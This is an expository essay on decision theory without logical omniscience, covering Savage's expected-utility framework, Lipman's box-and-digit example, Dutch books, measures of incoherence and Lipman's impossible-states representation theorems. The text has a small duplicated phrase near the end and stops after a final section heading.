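# Decision theory without logical omniscience in economic theory

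## Expected utility and the assumption that all logical consequences are known

Decision theory studies choice among options with uncertain outcomes. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use it to evaluate, predict and sometimes make choices. In its standard form, expected utility theory, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds the products, and chooses the option with the highest total. The theory puts few limits on what the agent may want or believe, but it assumes, usually implicitly, that the agent is *logically omniscient*, meaning that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows.

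No person knows all the logical consequences of what they know. Someone can know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference without knowing all the theorems, as Lipman (1999) notes in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*. Yet most formal models of judgement and decision assume logical omniscience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, and Lipman knew of essentially no earlier formal treatment of its failure in the economics literature. The assumption is easy to miss because it is not on the usual list of axioms but is implicit in what the axioms are about.

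### Savage's framework

Economists mostly use the version of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*. In the second edition, Savage (1972) begins with an object about which a person is uncertain, which he calls the world. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an *event* is a set of states. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that assigns one consequence to each state.

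In his example, a cook making an omelet already has five good eggs in the bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The figures in the table are one possible cook's *utilities*, which measure how much he likes each consequence.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
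| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

The expected utility of an act *f* is the sum, over all states *s*, of the probability of the state times the utility of what the act yields there:

EU(*f*) = Σ p(*s*) · u(*f*(*s*))

If the cook thinks the egg has one chance in ten of being rotten, using the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, compared with 8.8 for the saucer and 7.1 for throwing the egg away, so he should use the bowl. The saucer becomes the best act if the chance is above one in eight, and throwing the egg away becomes best if it is above two in three. These probabilities are *subjective* because they measure this cook's confidence, and another cook with the same evidence may reasonably hold different ones.

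Savage sees no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequence in every state, so he defines them as the same act.

So far the probabilities and utilities have been taken as given. Savage derives them from preferences between acts. He requires the preferences to form a ranking, which means that the person can compare any two acts and that the preferences are never circular. He then appeals to what he calls the *sure-thing principle*. Suppose a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election bears on its value. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, describe this as an informal dominance idea (an act that is at least as good however things turn out is at least as good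 overall) which motivates two of Savage's formal postulates. One requires the person to disregard any state in which the two acts being compared have the same consequence. If two properties would do equally well under a Democrat, only the Republican case can decide between them. The other requires the person to rank consequences the same way whichever event obtains.

A person who prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket may change his mind on learning that the picnic will not be near water, which seems to violate the second of those postulates. Savage replies that owning the suit is not a consequence. Consequences are things like a swim with friends, or an afternoon on a beach with a useless racket, and the news does not change how he ranks them. The reply works, but it means that an agent must put a lot into its description of a problem before the theory applies.

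A *representation theorem* proves that preferences obeying certain axioms "are representable by a function that is maximised by the agent", as the philosopher Johanna Thoma puts it in her survey *Decision Theory*. For expected utility, this means that there exist a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Preferences can reveal probabilities. For example, someone who would rather win a prize if a Republican is elected than win the same prize if it snows in Chicago in May must think the election result more probable than the snow. Savage's theorem extends this to a full set of probabilities, together with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature. The theorem requires the agent to rank a very large set of acts, some of them absurd, such as Thoma's example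 of an act that brings the agent great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

Theorists disagree about whether the resulting probabilities and utilities are real degrees of belief and desire or only a convenient summary of preferences. On the second view, which Thoma attributes to Savage, the agent merely chooses *as if* maximizing expected utility. The theorem does not settle the matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Thoma also distinguishes between using the theory to judge choices and using it to guide them. An observer may judge an act rational because it had the highest expected utility, even if the agent never worked that out and could not have done so, so a theory that is good for judging may be poor for guiding. Savage wanted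 the axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency".

### Where logical omniscience enters

On the standard interpretation, a state is complete and logically consistent. Lipman traces logical omniscience to the word "consistent". An example is a language with only three sentences: *p*, the negation of *p*, and "*p* or not *p*". No consistent state can contain both *p* and its negation, so there are two states. *p* is true in one and its negation is true in the other, while "*p* or not *p*" is true in both. The agent's probabilities for the two states add up to one, so "*p* or not *p*" has probability one. An agent who hears it announced learns nothing, because it excludes no state.

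That result seems acceptable for so short a sentence, but the same argument applies to every theorem, however long its proof. Lipman counts a fact as known, roughly, when it is true in every state. Suppose the agent knows the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference, so that these hold in every state. If each state is consistent, all the theorems hold in every state too, and the agent gives them probability one, including those that no mathematician has yet proved.

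The model also treats logically equivalent sentences as the same event. "The number is even" and "the square of the number is even", for example, are true in exactly the same states, so they have the same probability. Lipman states the consequence as a proposition about information. If two pieces of information are logically equivalent, they leave the same set of states possible, so every act has the same expected utility after either one, and the agent's preferences must be the same too. He traces the problem to identifying a piece of information with the set of states in which it is true, rather than to adding up utilities across states or using Bayes' rule to update probabilities. An economist could therefore drop additive probability and still be assuming logical omniscience, as long as the model's states are consistent.

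Savage noticed this assumption early. A footnote in his second chapter concedes that a person whose behaviour is logical "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions", meaning those that some procedure can settle. Yet he lists the complete decimal expansion of π among his examples of things a person might be uncertain about. He calls the example a little anomalous, because the person could in principle remove the uncertainty by thinking hard enough. Some pages later he adds that anyone who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply could name the ten-thousandth digit of π and would have no reason to study mathematics. He returned to the problem in 1967 but offered no solution.

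### The box and the hundred dollars

Lipman's own example also depends on a ten-thousandth digit, this time of the square root of 2. An agent can choose either $100 or a box. According to a rule written on a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. Lipman stipulates that the digit is not 1, so the box holds $200. The agent has read and understood the rule but has not calculated the digit.

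In Savage's framework, the $100 is a constant act, which yields $100 in every state. The box is the act that yields nothing in states where the digit is 1 and $200 in all others. The definition of a square root implies that the digit is not 1, so no consistent state has a 1 in that place, and the box yields $200 in every state. Acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act, so the box is the same act as a sure $200, and the model cannot represent the agent's doubt about the digit. Had the digit been 1, the box would have been the same act as receiving nothing for sure. The model can therefore value the box only at $200 or at zero.

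An ordinary person would put it in between. If the agent gives each of the ten digits one chance in ten and is indifferent to risk, it values the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180. In Lipman's original choice, this agent takes the box, as the standard theory predicts. If the sure payment rises to $190, the uncertain agent takes the cash, and by the standard theory it gives up $10 that it knew it could have. An agent that dislikes risk enough might take even the $100. Both choices seem reasonable for someone who can't work out the digit, and the agent isn't missing information in the usual sense, since it has been given the whole rule.

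A natural response is to add some states in which the digit is 1, although such states contradict mathematics. Lipman's theory is largely an account of how to admit them.

### Three shortfalls that look alike

The agent with the box has *not computed a consequence* of what it knows. It can describe every relevant possibility (the digit is 0, 1, and so on up to 9) and lacks only a calculation. Real agents fall short of the standard theory in at least two other ways that people often confuse with this one.

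An agent may not have conceived of a possibility. Savage imagines a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. He splits the two states of the egg, good and rotten, into four, according to whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. This works for a cook who has thought of the question, but a cook who has never considered that eggs go bad has no such states to split, and deduction from what he already believes may not supply them. Lipman mentions a separate line of work on this problem, which the economist David Kreps began in 1979 with agents who recognize that they have not foreseen everything.

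An agent may also react differently to descriptions that it knows are equivalent. A patient may consent to an operation when told that nine in ten patients survive it, but refuse when told that one in ten dies, even though he knows that both figures describe the same risk. Economists use the term "framing effects" both for this and for cases where the agent has not worked out that the descriptions are equivalent. Lipman does not object to this broad use of the term, but his theory covers only agents who fail to see the equivalence.

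An observer may not be able to distinguish these cases from choices alone. The patient who knows that the two figures are equivalent and a patient who cannot subtract will both consent under one description and refuse under the other, so both violate Lipman's proposition about equivalent information. One has to intervene to see the difference. Explaining the equivalence should change the mind of the patient who could not subtract, but it will not change the mind of the patient who already knew. The cook who had never heard of rotten eggs needs to learn that eggs can be rotten, which he could not do by calculating faster.

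### Dutch books

According to a well-known argument, the agent who values the box at $180 is making a mistake because it is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. According to the Dutch book theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, betting rates that violate the axioms of probability always permit such a set of bets. A converse theorem holds that rates that satisfy the axioms, called *coherent* rates, do not, given suitable limits on the bets. The axioms assign probability one to tautologies such as "*p* or not *p*", and in stronger versions to all logical or all necessary truths, so doubt about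 a digit of √2 is incoherent on the strongest version. The agent with the box would accept $180 in return for a promise to pay out whatever the box contains, and would then owe $200, a certain loss of $20. It is less clear whether this makes the doubt irrational. The agent can decline to bet, and a bookmaker may need to know some very complicated logical truth to exploit it. There is also no general procedure for deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth, so if a "sure" loss has to be one that a procedure could detect, it is too much to demand probability one for all logical truths. This last objection does not apply to the digit of √2, because a routine calculation finds it, and anyone who has done the calculation can win the $20 from the agent.

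## Savage's doubt and the case for keeping the assumption

The calculation that would settle the agent's doubt about the box takes time, which may be worth more than the right answer. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), written for a panel discussion, Savage imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage thought that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. He suspected that it could not, but was unable to prove it. He also accepted that the theory might be fine as it stands and that people might instead need a clearer account of how to use it.

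A small bet shows the difficulty. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $10 if a certain digit of π is 7, and a buyer gives each possible digit one chance in ten. If she buys without calculating, she expects to break even. If she finds the digit first, she will buy only if it is 7, so she has one chance in ten of a $9 profit. Finding the digit is worth 90 cents to her, so she should not pay a dollar to do it. This seemingly sensible reasoning starts from a probability of one in ten, which the standard theory forbids. An agent who obeys the theory is already certain of the digit, so the computation is worth nothing to her. The theory thus requires people to bet as though they had done the computation, yet gives them no reason to do it. Savage did not say what paradox he feared, but any theory of thinking costs has to deal with this oddity.

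### Excusable mistakes

One response is to leave the theory alone and treat incoherence as a mistake, even when it is excusable. An accountant who slips on the fortieth page of a long sum has made a mistake, even if nobody would blame her. Similarly, the agent who values the box at $180 may have been wise not to calculate, but $180 is still the wrong value, because the rule on the blackboard implies $200. On this view, Savage's theory addresses only whether someone's betting prices fit what she knows, not whether she did well to stop thinking.

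The ideal also helps explain why calculation is worth doing. Someone who starts by giving each digit a probability of one in ten and ends up certain of the right one has improved her opinion, and the coherent probabilities specify the opinion she was moving towards. A theory in which her initial probabilities were not defective would need to explain the improvement another way.

This is a good defence of the theory as a standard for judging choices, but it does little to defend it as a guide to making them. The agent at the blackboard learns only what it already knew, that the right value is either $200 or nothing, depending on the digit. Savage wanted to use the axioms to police his own decisions, and here he could not check his price without first doing the calculation he was trying to avoid.

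### The regress of thinking costs

The defender can also argue that the obvious alternative leads to a regress. If thinking takes time and effort, an agent should think only as much as is worthwhile, but deciding how much is worthwhile also takes thought. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, illustrated the problem with an earlier version of the box. An agent can take $100, or a payment that is zero if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The figures that follow are illustrative and apply to an agent who is indifferent to risk.

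Suppose the agent thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, so that the uncertain payment has an expected value of $100. If it tested the number before choosing, it would collect $200 half the time and $100 the other half, an average of $150, less the cost of the test. The agent does not know this cost but thinks $20 and $120 are equally likely, an average of $70, so testing looks worse than simply taking the $100. Now suppose it can find out the cost of the test for $5. It would run the test only if the cost were $20, and would otherwise take the $100.

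| Option | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|
| Take the $100 | $100 |
| Take the uncertain payment without testing | $100 |
| Test the number, then choose | $150 − $70 = $80 |
| Find out the cost of the test, then decide whether to run it | $115 − $5 = $110 |

A theorist who stopped at the third row would predict that the agent does no thinking, but the fourth row reverses that prediction. There is no obvious reason to stop at the fourth row either, since the agent may doubt that the $5 enquiry is reliable and may be able to spend something on checking it. Lipman's examples of higher-level options include buying a book of algorithms and learning a new programming language.

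Each new option can raise new doubts, which can bring further options for reducing them, and so on. A theorist who assumes at some level that the agent picks the best option is assuming the perfect rationality he denied one level down, but if he never assumes it, his theory never predicts a choice. The standard theory has the advantage of avoiding this regress, because a logically omniscient agent has no doubts of this kind.

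### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman answers that the regress is a problem for the theorist and not for the agent. The agent does not have to climb through the levels, because it can always act on its first impression. What the theorist needs is a complete list of the agent's options, including every way in which the agent could reduce its doubts about anything on the list. Let *U*(*O*) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options *O*, and let *D* give the options available for resolving a given uncertainty, together with the original actions. The theorist is looking for a *fixed point*, a set of options that this process leaves unchanged:

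*O* = *D*(*U*(*O*))

Lipman builds the list up from the basic actions. He represents the agent's doubts about them with a set of states, some of which may be logically inconsistent. He then constructs *decision procedures* from these states. A procedure starts with either an action or a computation, and if it starts with a computation, it specifies what to do after each possible result. The agent may also be unsure about these procedures, for example about what they cost, so Lipman adds states for these doubts and constructs further procedures from the enlarged set.

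Repeating this once for each whole number is generally not enough. A procedure could perform a computation about a doubt at the first level, then one about a doubt at the second level, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no numbered level, since each level contains only computations about the levels below it. But it is an option once all the numbered levels are in place, and the agent may have doubts about it. Lipman therefore continues the construction using the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He proves that the levels eventually stop producing new options, as long as there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels a single computation can draw on. The proof chooses a level so high that no procedure contains enough computations to form a sequence that climbs to it.

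At the fixed point, the theorist can assume that the agent chooses whatever seems best to it. The model already includes every doubt and every means of reducing it, so nothing outside it could explain why an agent would see one option as best and choose another. Lipman concludes that we can consistently suppose that an agent has limited rationality and also makes the best of its limitations. This removes one of the main reasons to expect the paradox that Savage feared.

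Lipman's proof shows that a suitable model exists but not how to construct it from the facts of the problem, so it gives no rule for thinking well. It also takes the agent's first impressions as given, and Lipman calls the formation of those impressions an important and difficult problem. They may depend on how the options are presented. Someone choosing among 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is better than the first, but may not notice if the better one is in row 20,000. An agent who wants to know how long to think learns only that it should do what seems best, and if its impressions are foolish, a foolish choice counts as optimal. The regress is therefore a weaker argument for logical omniscience than it first appears, though a defender of the assumption can still say that Lipman has offered no rival standard. Lipman returned to Savage's question in 1999 with a theory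 that derives impossible states from preferences.

### Probabilities that respect only what the agent has worked out

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same issue of the journal with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He saw the remote digit of π as one instance of an entirely general difficulty. He proposed that a person's probabilities need to be consistent only with what she has worked out. She can know the definition of √2 and still treat all ten values of a remote digit as possible, until a calculation rules out nine of them. Calculation is then a way of learning, much like looking out of the window to see whether it is raining. Lipman adopts the same approach and describes Hacking's paper as apparently the first to discuss it.

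The proposal makes Savage's bettor reasonable, but it may excuse too much. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, ask what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices if the agent decides what counts as possible. The man who buys both 60-cent rain tickets could say he had not worked out that it must either rain or not. He loses that excuse once somebody points this out, so Hacking's view still allows some criticism, though a person can avoid it by reasoning less.

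Later philosophers tried to specify in advance which consequences a person must recognize. According to Seidenfeld and colleagues, Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal covered only the logic of connectives such as "and" and "not", while Haim Gaifman in 2004 restricted the rules of inference so that logically equivalent sentences need not automatically have the same probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that a real person's gaps in reasoning need not follow either pattern. They also complain that none of these proposals, including Hacking's, provides a decision theory. That is a little harsh, since a person who gives the digit one chance in ten of being 1 can put that number into the expected utility formula and value the box at $180. But the formula doesn't determine whether she should calculate before she chooses, which was Savage's question.

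The British statistician I. J. Good also allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. A chess player may become more confident of winning as she analyses a position, although she has received no new evidence in the ordinary sense. Good called such probabilities "evolving", and later "dynamic". He also thought that a rational person should allow for the time and effort that thinking takes when maximizing expected utility, which raises the problem of the regress. His idea allows the changes that Savage's theory rules out, but it gives no rule for which changes a person ought to make, so it also covers a chess player who grows confident through wishful thinking.

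Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss another device of Good's, the "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who knows more than he reports. In their example, a statistician knows that π begins 3.14159 but not what the next digit is. The stooge draws a square inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and picks points in the circle at random. The share that lands in the square will be close to 2/π. The stooge tells the statistician only that he is sampling points from some region, so she can treat the region's share of the circle as an ordinary unknown quantity and assign coherent probabilities to its possible values. After 10 quadrillion imagined draws, she is more than 99.9% sure that the share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The stooge, who knows that the share is 2/π, can report that the missing digit is almost certainly 2.

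The statistician has learned about mathematics without being incoherent, but only because the stooge concealed the shape of the region. This violates the usual requirement that people use all their evidence. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that she has no clear way to specify what she knows about π so that the stooge can choose the right substitute quantity. The method also gives her no way to decide whether the digit is worth 10 quadrillion draws.

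The philosopher Abner Shimony also commented on Savage's paper, in *Amplifying Personal Probability Theory* (1967). He contrasted Savage's candour with some scientists' habit of answering philosophers with technical results of doubtful relevance. He thought that Savage's questions were difficult and that philosophers had a responsibility to take them up.

### Measuring departures from coherence

If incoherence is a fault, some cases are surely worse than others. Rounding coherent probabilities to ten decimal places may make them incoherent, but this hardly seems as bad as rounding them to two. The traditional test classes both results simply as incoherent. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) proposed measuring incoherence by the rate at which an opponent can make an incoherent person lose for certain. This keeps coherence as the ideal and gives people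 who can't reach it a way to tell how far off they are.

The size of the sure loss will not do as a measure, because an opponent can double it by doubling the bets. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets:

rate of incoherence = largest value of (guaranteed loss ÷ size of the bets)

The opponent chooses the stake on each bet to make this ratio as large as possible. For the two 60-cent rain tickets, equal stakes are best. If one stake is at least one and a half times the other, there is no sure loss. A buyer of one ticket of each kind is sure to lose 20 cents. The rate depends on how one measures the size of the bets.

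| Size of the bets | Total for the two tickets | Rate of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of the tickets | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| The most the buyer could lose on each ticket | $1.20 | 0.17 |
| The most the opponent could lose on each ticket | $0.80 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the larger of the two bets instead of their sum doubles each rate. There is therefore no single degree of incoherence, and rates can be compared only if they are calculated the same way. Julia Staffel's *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares several such measures and argues that one version based on Dutch books, along with a matching measure of distance from the nearest coherent probabilities, best captures how incoherent a person is overall. A worst-case rate can ignore some of a person's prices. Schervish and colleagues give the example of someone who will pay 10, 80 and 70 cents for $1 tickets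 on three events, exactly one of which must happen. Measured by total face value, the rate is 0.25 if the opponent uses only the two expensive tickets and 0.20 if he uses all three, so the price of the first ticket has no effect on the worst-case rate.

For mathematical facts, face value is the best divisor. Suppose someone overpays for a ticket whose value is mathematically certain. Her guaranteed loss is also her greatest possible loss, so dividing the first by the second gives a rate of 1 whether she overpays by a cent or by a dollar. Dividing the loss by face value shows the size of the error. If the agent with the box will trade a $1 ticket on "the digit is not 1" for 90 cents, the ticket is worth $1, so the rate is 0.1. But if the box is treated as one unit, worth $200 and valued by the agent at $180, the rate is 20. Schervish and colleagues accept this dependence on units because an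 incoherent person need not price large and small versions of a bet in proportion.

A more serious difficulty is that, for Savage's digit, the measure can give the same rate to someone who admits ignorance and someone who is confident of something false. Suppose one person gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, while another gives 0.9 to a wrong digit and 0.1 to the right one. Either will sell a $1 ticket on the right digit for 10 cents and lose 90 cents, and no other bet does worse, so both have a rate of 0.9. The measure also requires the true digit, so neither person can work out her own rate before calculating the digit.

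Even so, the approach gives some guidance to people who know they are incoherent. Suppose someone prices $1 tickets on three events at 30 cents each, although exactly one of the events must happen and the prices should add up to a dollar. She must then price a bet on the third event against the first, with her money back if the second occurs. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that she can use the ordinary rule for conditional probability, 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, without increasing her rate of incoherence. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a person who starts with incoherent probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule on repeated observations will almost surely approach the truth, while her rate of incoherence falls towards zero. The statistician can therefore do without the stooge and instead sample points from a square she knows is inscribed in the circle, spread her probability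 over possible values of 2/π, and accept some incoherence while she learns.

These results concern which prices to set, and a person who sets prices has a freedom that Savage's bettor lacks. Seidenfeld and colleagues let her name a low price for buying and a higher one for selling, and decline to trade at prices in between, so she could avoid any sure loss by making the gap wide enough. Logical induction instead limits who may offer the bets. The agent choosing between the box and $190 cannot decline, since leaving the box means taking the cash. It can calculate first, and by its own probabilities it would then have a nine in ten chance of collecting $200 and a one in ten chance of taking the $190, an average of $199. Calculating is therefore worth up to $9 to the agent. That figure depends only on the agent's probabilities and the payoffs, not on its rate of incoherence.

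## Lipman's impossible states

An agent that gives the digit a one-in-ten chance of being 1 must treat some state in which it is 1 as possible, and every such state contradicts mathematics. More generally, anyone who describes beliefs using states must either assume that the agent knows everything its knowledge implies or accept some inconsistent states. Lipman credits this point to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, among others. Hintikka called the inconsistent states impossible possible worlds. Logicians have proposed many systems of this kind, but Lipman objects in *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents* that none of them is obviously the right one. He proposes deriving the impossible states from the agent's preferences, so that its logic has the same basis as its utilities and subjective probabilities. His 1999 theory does this for expected utility.

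Logicians also have remedies that avoid impossible states. One is to list the sentences the agent is aware of and count it as believing only sentences on the list. Cozic (2005) argues in *Impossible states at work* that such remedies are hard to combine with a theory of choice. A choice rule such as maximizing expected utility works on states, so adding a list of sentences doesn't change what the agent chooses, and it is unclear how to rewrite the rule so that it would. The usual rules apply unchanged to impossible states, which are just additional states. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, which compares four approaches, also suggests that impossible states may suit descriptions of how the world looks to an agent.

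### Why not assume more states?

Lipman gives three reasons for not adding impossible states to Savage's framework by hand. That approach would be simpler. It would require a state to be complete but not necessarily consistent, and would leave the rest of the framework unchanged.

Savage's agent ranks all acts, which are functions from states to consequences, so adding states adds acts. The square root of 2 has only one decimal expansion, so a model of bets on its digits needs only one consistent state, and an act in that model is an amount of money. Suppose the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks each could be anything from 0 to 9. Lipman puts the number of states at 100,000 or more. One state for every conceivable string of digits would make 10 to the power 10,000. The agent would have to rank every way of assigning payments to the states. It seems odd to model an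 agent's limitations by making it compare far more options than Savage required.

It is also unclear which states belong in the model. Suppose the rule on the blackboard is that the box holds 200 × 1 dollars, and the agent understands multiplication but does not realize that this is $200. The model must then include a state in which 200 × 1 is something else. On a rainy day, we can still consistently describe a dry day, but we cannot consistently describe a world in which multiplication works as usual and 200 × 1 is not 200. Lipman asks what could justify including such a state.

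He thinks the most important difficulty may concern learning. Savage's axioms require the agent to have sensible preferences after learning any event, and some events in an enlarged model are logically impossible. For example, it is hard to say which of three envelopes of money someone could sensibly choose after learning that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*.

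Deriving the states from preferences avoids these problems. The agent ranks only ordinary acts, defined on the consistent states. An impossible state enters the model only when it is needed to explain the agent's behaviour, and the modeller doesn't have to specify how the agent would respond to inconsistent information.

### A ranking for each piece of information

In the standard model, a piece of information is the set of states it leaves open, so two equivalent pieces of information are the same thing. Lipman instead treats pieces of information, which can be English sentences or mathematical formulas, as separate points in a set. He specifies which collections of them are consistent by the standards of correct logic. Each consistent collection is an *information set*, something the agent might learn. A possible state is a consistent collection to which nothing can be added without contradiction.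 Everything in the collection is true in that state, and everything else is false. Lipman assumes finitely many possible states.

Take an unknown whole number and three sentences about it:

- *p*: the number is even
- *q*: the square of the number is even
- *r*: the number is odd

Here *p* and *q* are equivalent, and *r* contradicts both. The consistent collections are the empty one, {*p*}, {*q*}, {*p*, *q*} and {*r*}. Only {*p*, *q*} and {*r*} would become inconsistent if any other sentence were added, so these are the possible states.

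The agent has a separate ranking of acts for each information set. It acts on this ranking after whatever thinking it does, and it need not know how it would respond to information it has not received. Savage begins with the single ranking the agent holds before it learns anything, and derives the later ones by assuming that the agent updates correctly. Lipman takes all the rankings as given because he wants to infer from them how the agent processes information. He concedes that an observer may never see enough of these rankings to test the theory conclusively.

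The acts are still Savage's. A $100 bet on *p* pays $100 in the state {*p*, *q*} and nothing in {*r*}. A $100 bet on *q* pays the same in each state, so the two bets are one act, and under Lipman's theorem the agent cannot prefer one to the other. The agent can, however, rank the same acts differently after receiving equivalent pieces of information. Lipman suggests description-dependent acts only as a possible extension, whereas *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern 2009) lets an agent fail to recognize that two acts are equivalent.

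If the only uncertainty in the model is about the digits of √2, the box is therefore still the same act as a sure $200, and the agent cannot rank them differently whatever it learns. The theorem does apply to the agent if the contents of the box are uncertain until someone writes the rule on the blackboard. There are then two possible states, one in which the box holds $200 and one in which it is empty, so the box and the sure $200 are different acts. Since the digit is not 1, "the box holds $200" and the rule on the blackboard are equivalent information, but the agent can value the box at $200 after hearing the first and at $180 after reading the second.

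### Building the states

Suppose the agent sees that an even number has an even square but cannot prove the converse. After learning *p*, it behaves just as it would after learning both *p* and *q*. After learning *q* alone, it behaves differently. Lipman defines *recognized equivalence* to capture this:

*I* ≡ *I*′ when *I* and *I*′ are logically equivalent and the agent ranks all acts the same way after either

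So {*p*} ≡ {*p*, *q*}, but the agent does not recognize {*q*} as equivalent to either. The definition does not cover the opposite mistake, in which the agent wrongly takes two pieces of information to be equivalent.

Lipman next defines what it is for one information set to be at least as informative as another, from the agent's point of view:

*I* ≥ *I*′ when *I* ≡ *I* ∪ *I*′, or *I* ≡ *I*′

Intuitively, *I* ≥ *I*′ means that *I*′ would tell the agent nothing new once it has *I*. In the example, {*p*} ≥ {*q*} because an agent that has learned *p* doesn't change its ranking when it also learns *q*, but {*q*} ≥ {*p*} does not hold. Kreps had used a similar ordering, with a different interpretation, for choices between menus.

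Now let *E* be an extended set of states, containing all the possible states and perhaps some impossible ones, and let *E*(*I*) be the states in *E* in which everything in *I* is true. Lipman wants *E*(*I*) and *E*(*I*′) to be the same exactly when *I* ≡ *I*′, so that the equivalences that hold across *E* are the ones the agent recognizes. His Theorem 1 shows that this happens exactly when the following holds for every pair of information sets:

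*I* ≥ *I*′ if and only if *E*(*I*) is contained in *E*(*I*′)

More informative news therefore leaves fewer states open. The two possible states cannot represent the agent in the example, because learning either *p* or *q* leaves only {*p*, *q*}. Adding the impossible state {*q*} solves the problem, because learning *p* excludes it and learning *q* does not. In that state the square is even but the number is neither even nor odd, since the state omits both *p* and *r*.

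Theorem 2 gives the condition under which a suitable *E* exists. Lipman calls it *consistency*, although it concerns the agent's rankings and not the consistency of sentences. It has two parts:

- If *I* ≥ *I*′ and *I*′ ≥ *I*″, then *I* ≥ *I*″.
- *I* ≥ *I*′ exactly when *I* is at least as informative as each single piece of information in *I*′.

An agent meets the condition if it recognizes every equivalence, or if it recognizes only that each information set is equivalent to itself.

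### Expected utility on the extended states

An ordinary act says nothing about what it pays in an impossible state. Lipman therefore needs a function *h* that extends each act *f* to the whole of *E* while leaving its payments in the possible states unchanged. If μ is a probability measure on *E* and *u* a utility function, the agent's expected utility from *f* after learning *I* is

[Σ μ(*s*) · *u*(*h*(*f*)(*s*))] ÷ Σ μ(*s*)

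where both sums run over the states in *E*(*I*). This is the usual formula for conditional expected utility, applied to a larger set of states.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to risk and gives equal probability to {*p*, *q*}, {*r*} and {*q*}. The agent thinks a $100 bet on *p* loses in {*q*}, because *p* is false there.

| What the agent learns | States left open | Value of a $100 bet on *p* |
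|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {*p*, *q*}, {*r*}, {*q*} | $33.33 |
| *p* | {*p*, *q*} | $100 |
| *q* | {*p*, *q*}, {*q*} | $50 |
| *p* and *q* | {*p*, *q*} | $100 |
| *r* | {*r*} | $0 |

In the standard theory, the bet is also worth $100 after the agent learns *q*. Lipman's agent would sell it for $60 after learning *q* but not after learning *p*.

Theorem 3 gives the conditions under which a representation of this kind exists. The agent must satisfy the consistency condition, and some utility function must represent each of its rankings (apart from those in which it is indifferent between all acts). These requirements are necessary, and Lipman makes them sufficient by adding either of two further conditions. The first is that the language contthe language contain at least one contradiction. The second, *weak state independence*, applies when the agent recognizes that its information settles which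 possible state obtains. The agent must then care only about what each act pays in that state, and must judge payments by the same utility function whichever state it is. That function must also take every value, however high or low.

Lipman considers the contradiction condition quite innocuous, though less economic in character. It admits some very strange agents, such as one that has learned that the number is odd and still prefers a bet that pays $100 if the number is even to a sure $90. Lipman's proof adds a copy of the state {*r*} in which a contradiction is also true. Nobody learns a contradiction, so no information can separate the copy from the original. The theorist may then suppose that in the copy the bet pays $100 and the sure $90 pays nothing. If the two states are equally likely, the bet is worth $50 and the cash $45, so the agent counts as maximizing expected utility. Weak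 state independence excludes this agent, so the version of the theorem that relies on that condition is more informative about how people choose.

Lipman's rankings come after the agent has finished thinking, so his theory does not follow a calculation as it proceeds. Cozic models this process by treating a deduction as the elimination of impossible states. In his example, a person gives probability 1/2 to an impossible state in which "it is sunny" is true and "it is sunny or windy" is false, and 1/8 to each of four ordinary states. She therefore gives the first sentence probability 3/4 and the second only 3/8. When she learns that the first implies the second, she rules out the impossible state and updates by Bayes' rule, and her probabilities become 1/2 and 3/4. Likewise, an agent that learns that the square is even, and then proves that the number is even too, rules out {*q*} and raises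 the value of its bet from $50 to $100.

### Why the theorem does not identify beliefs

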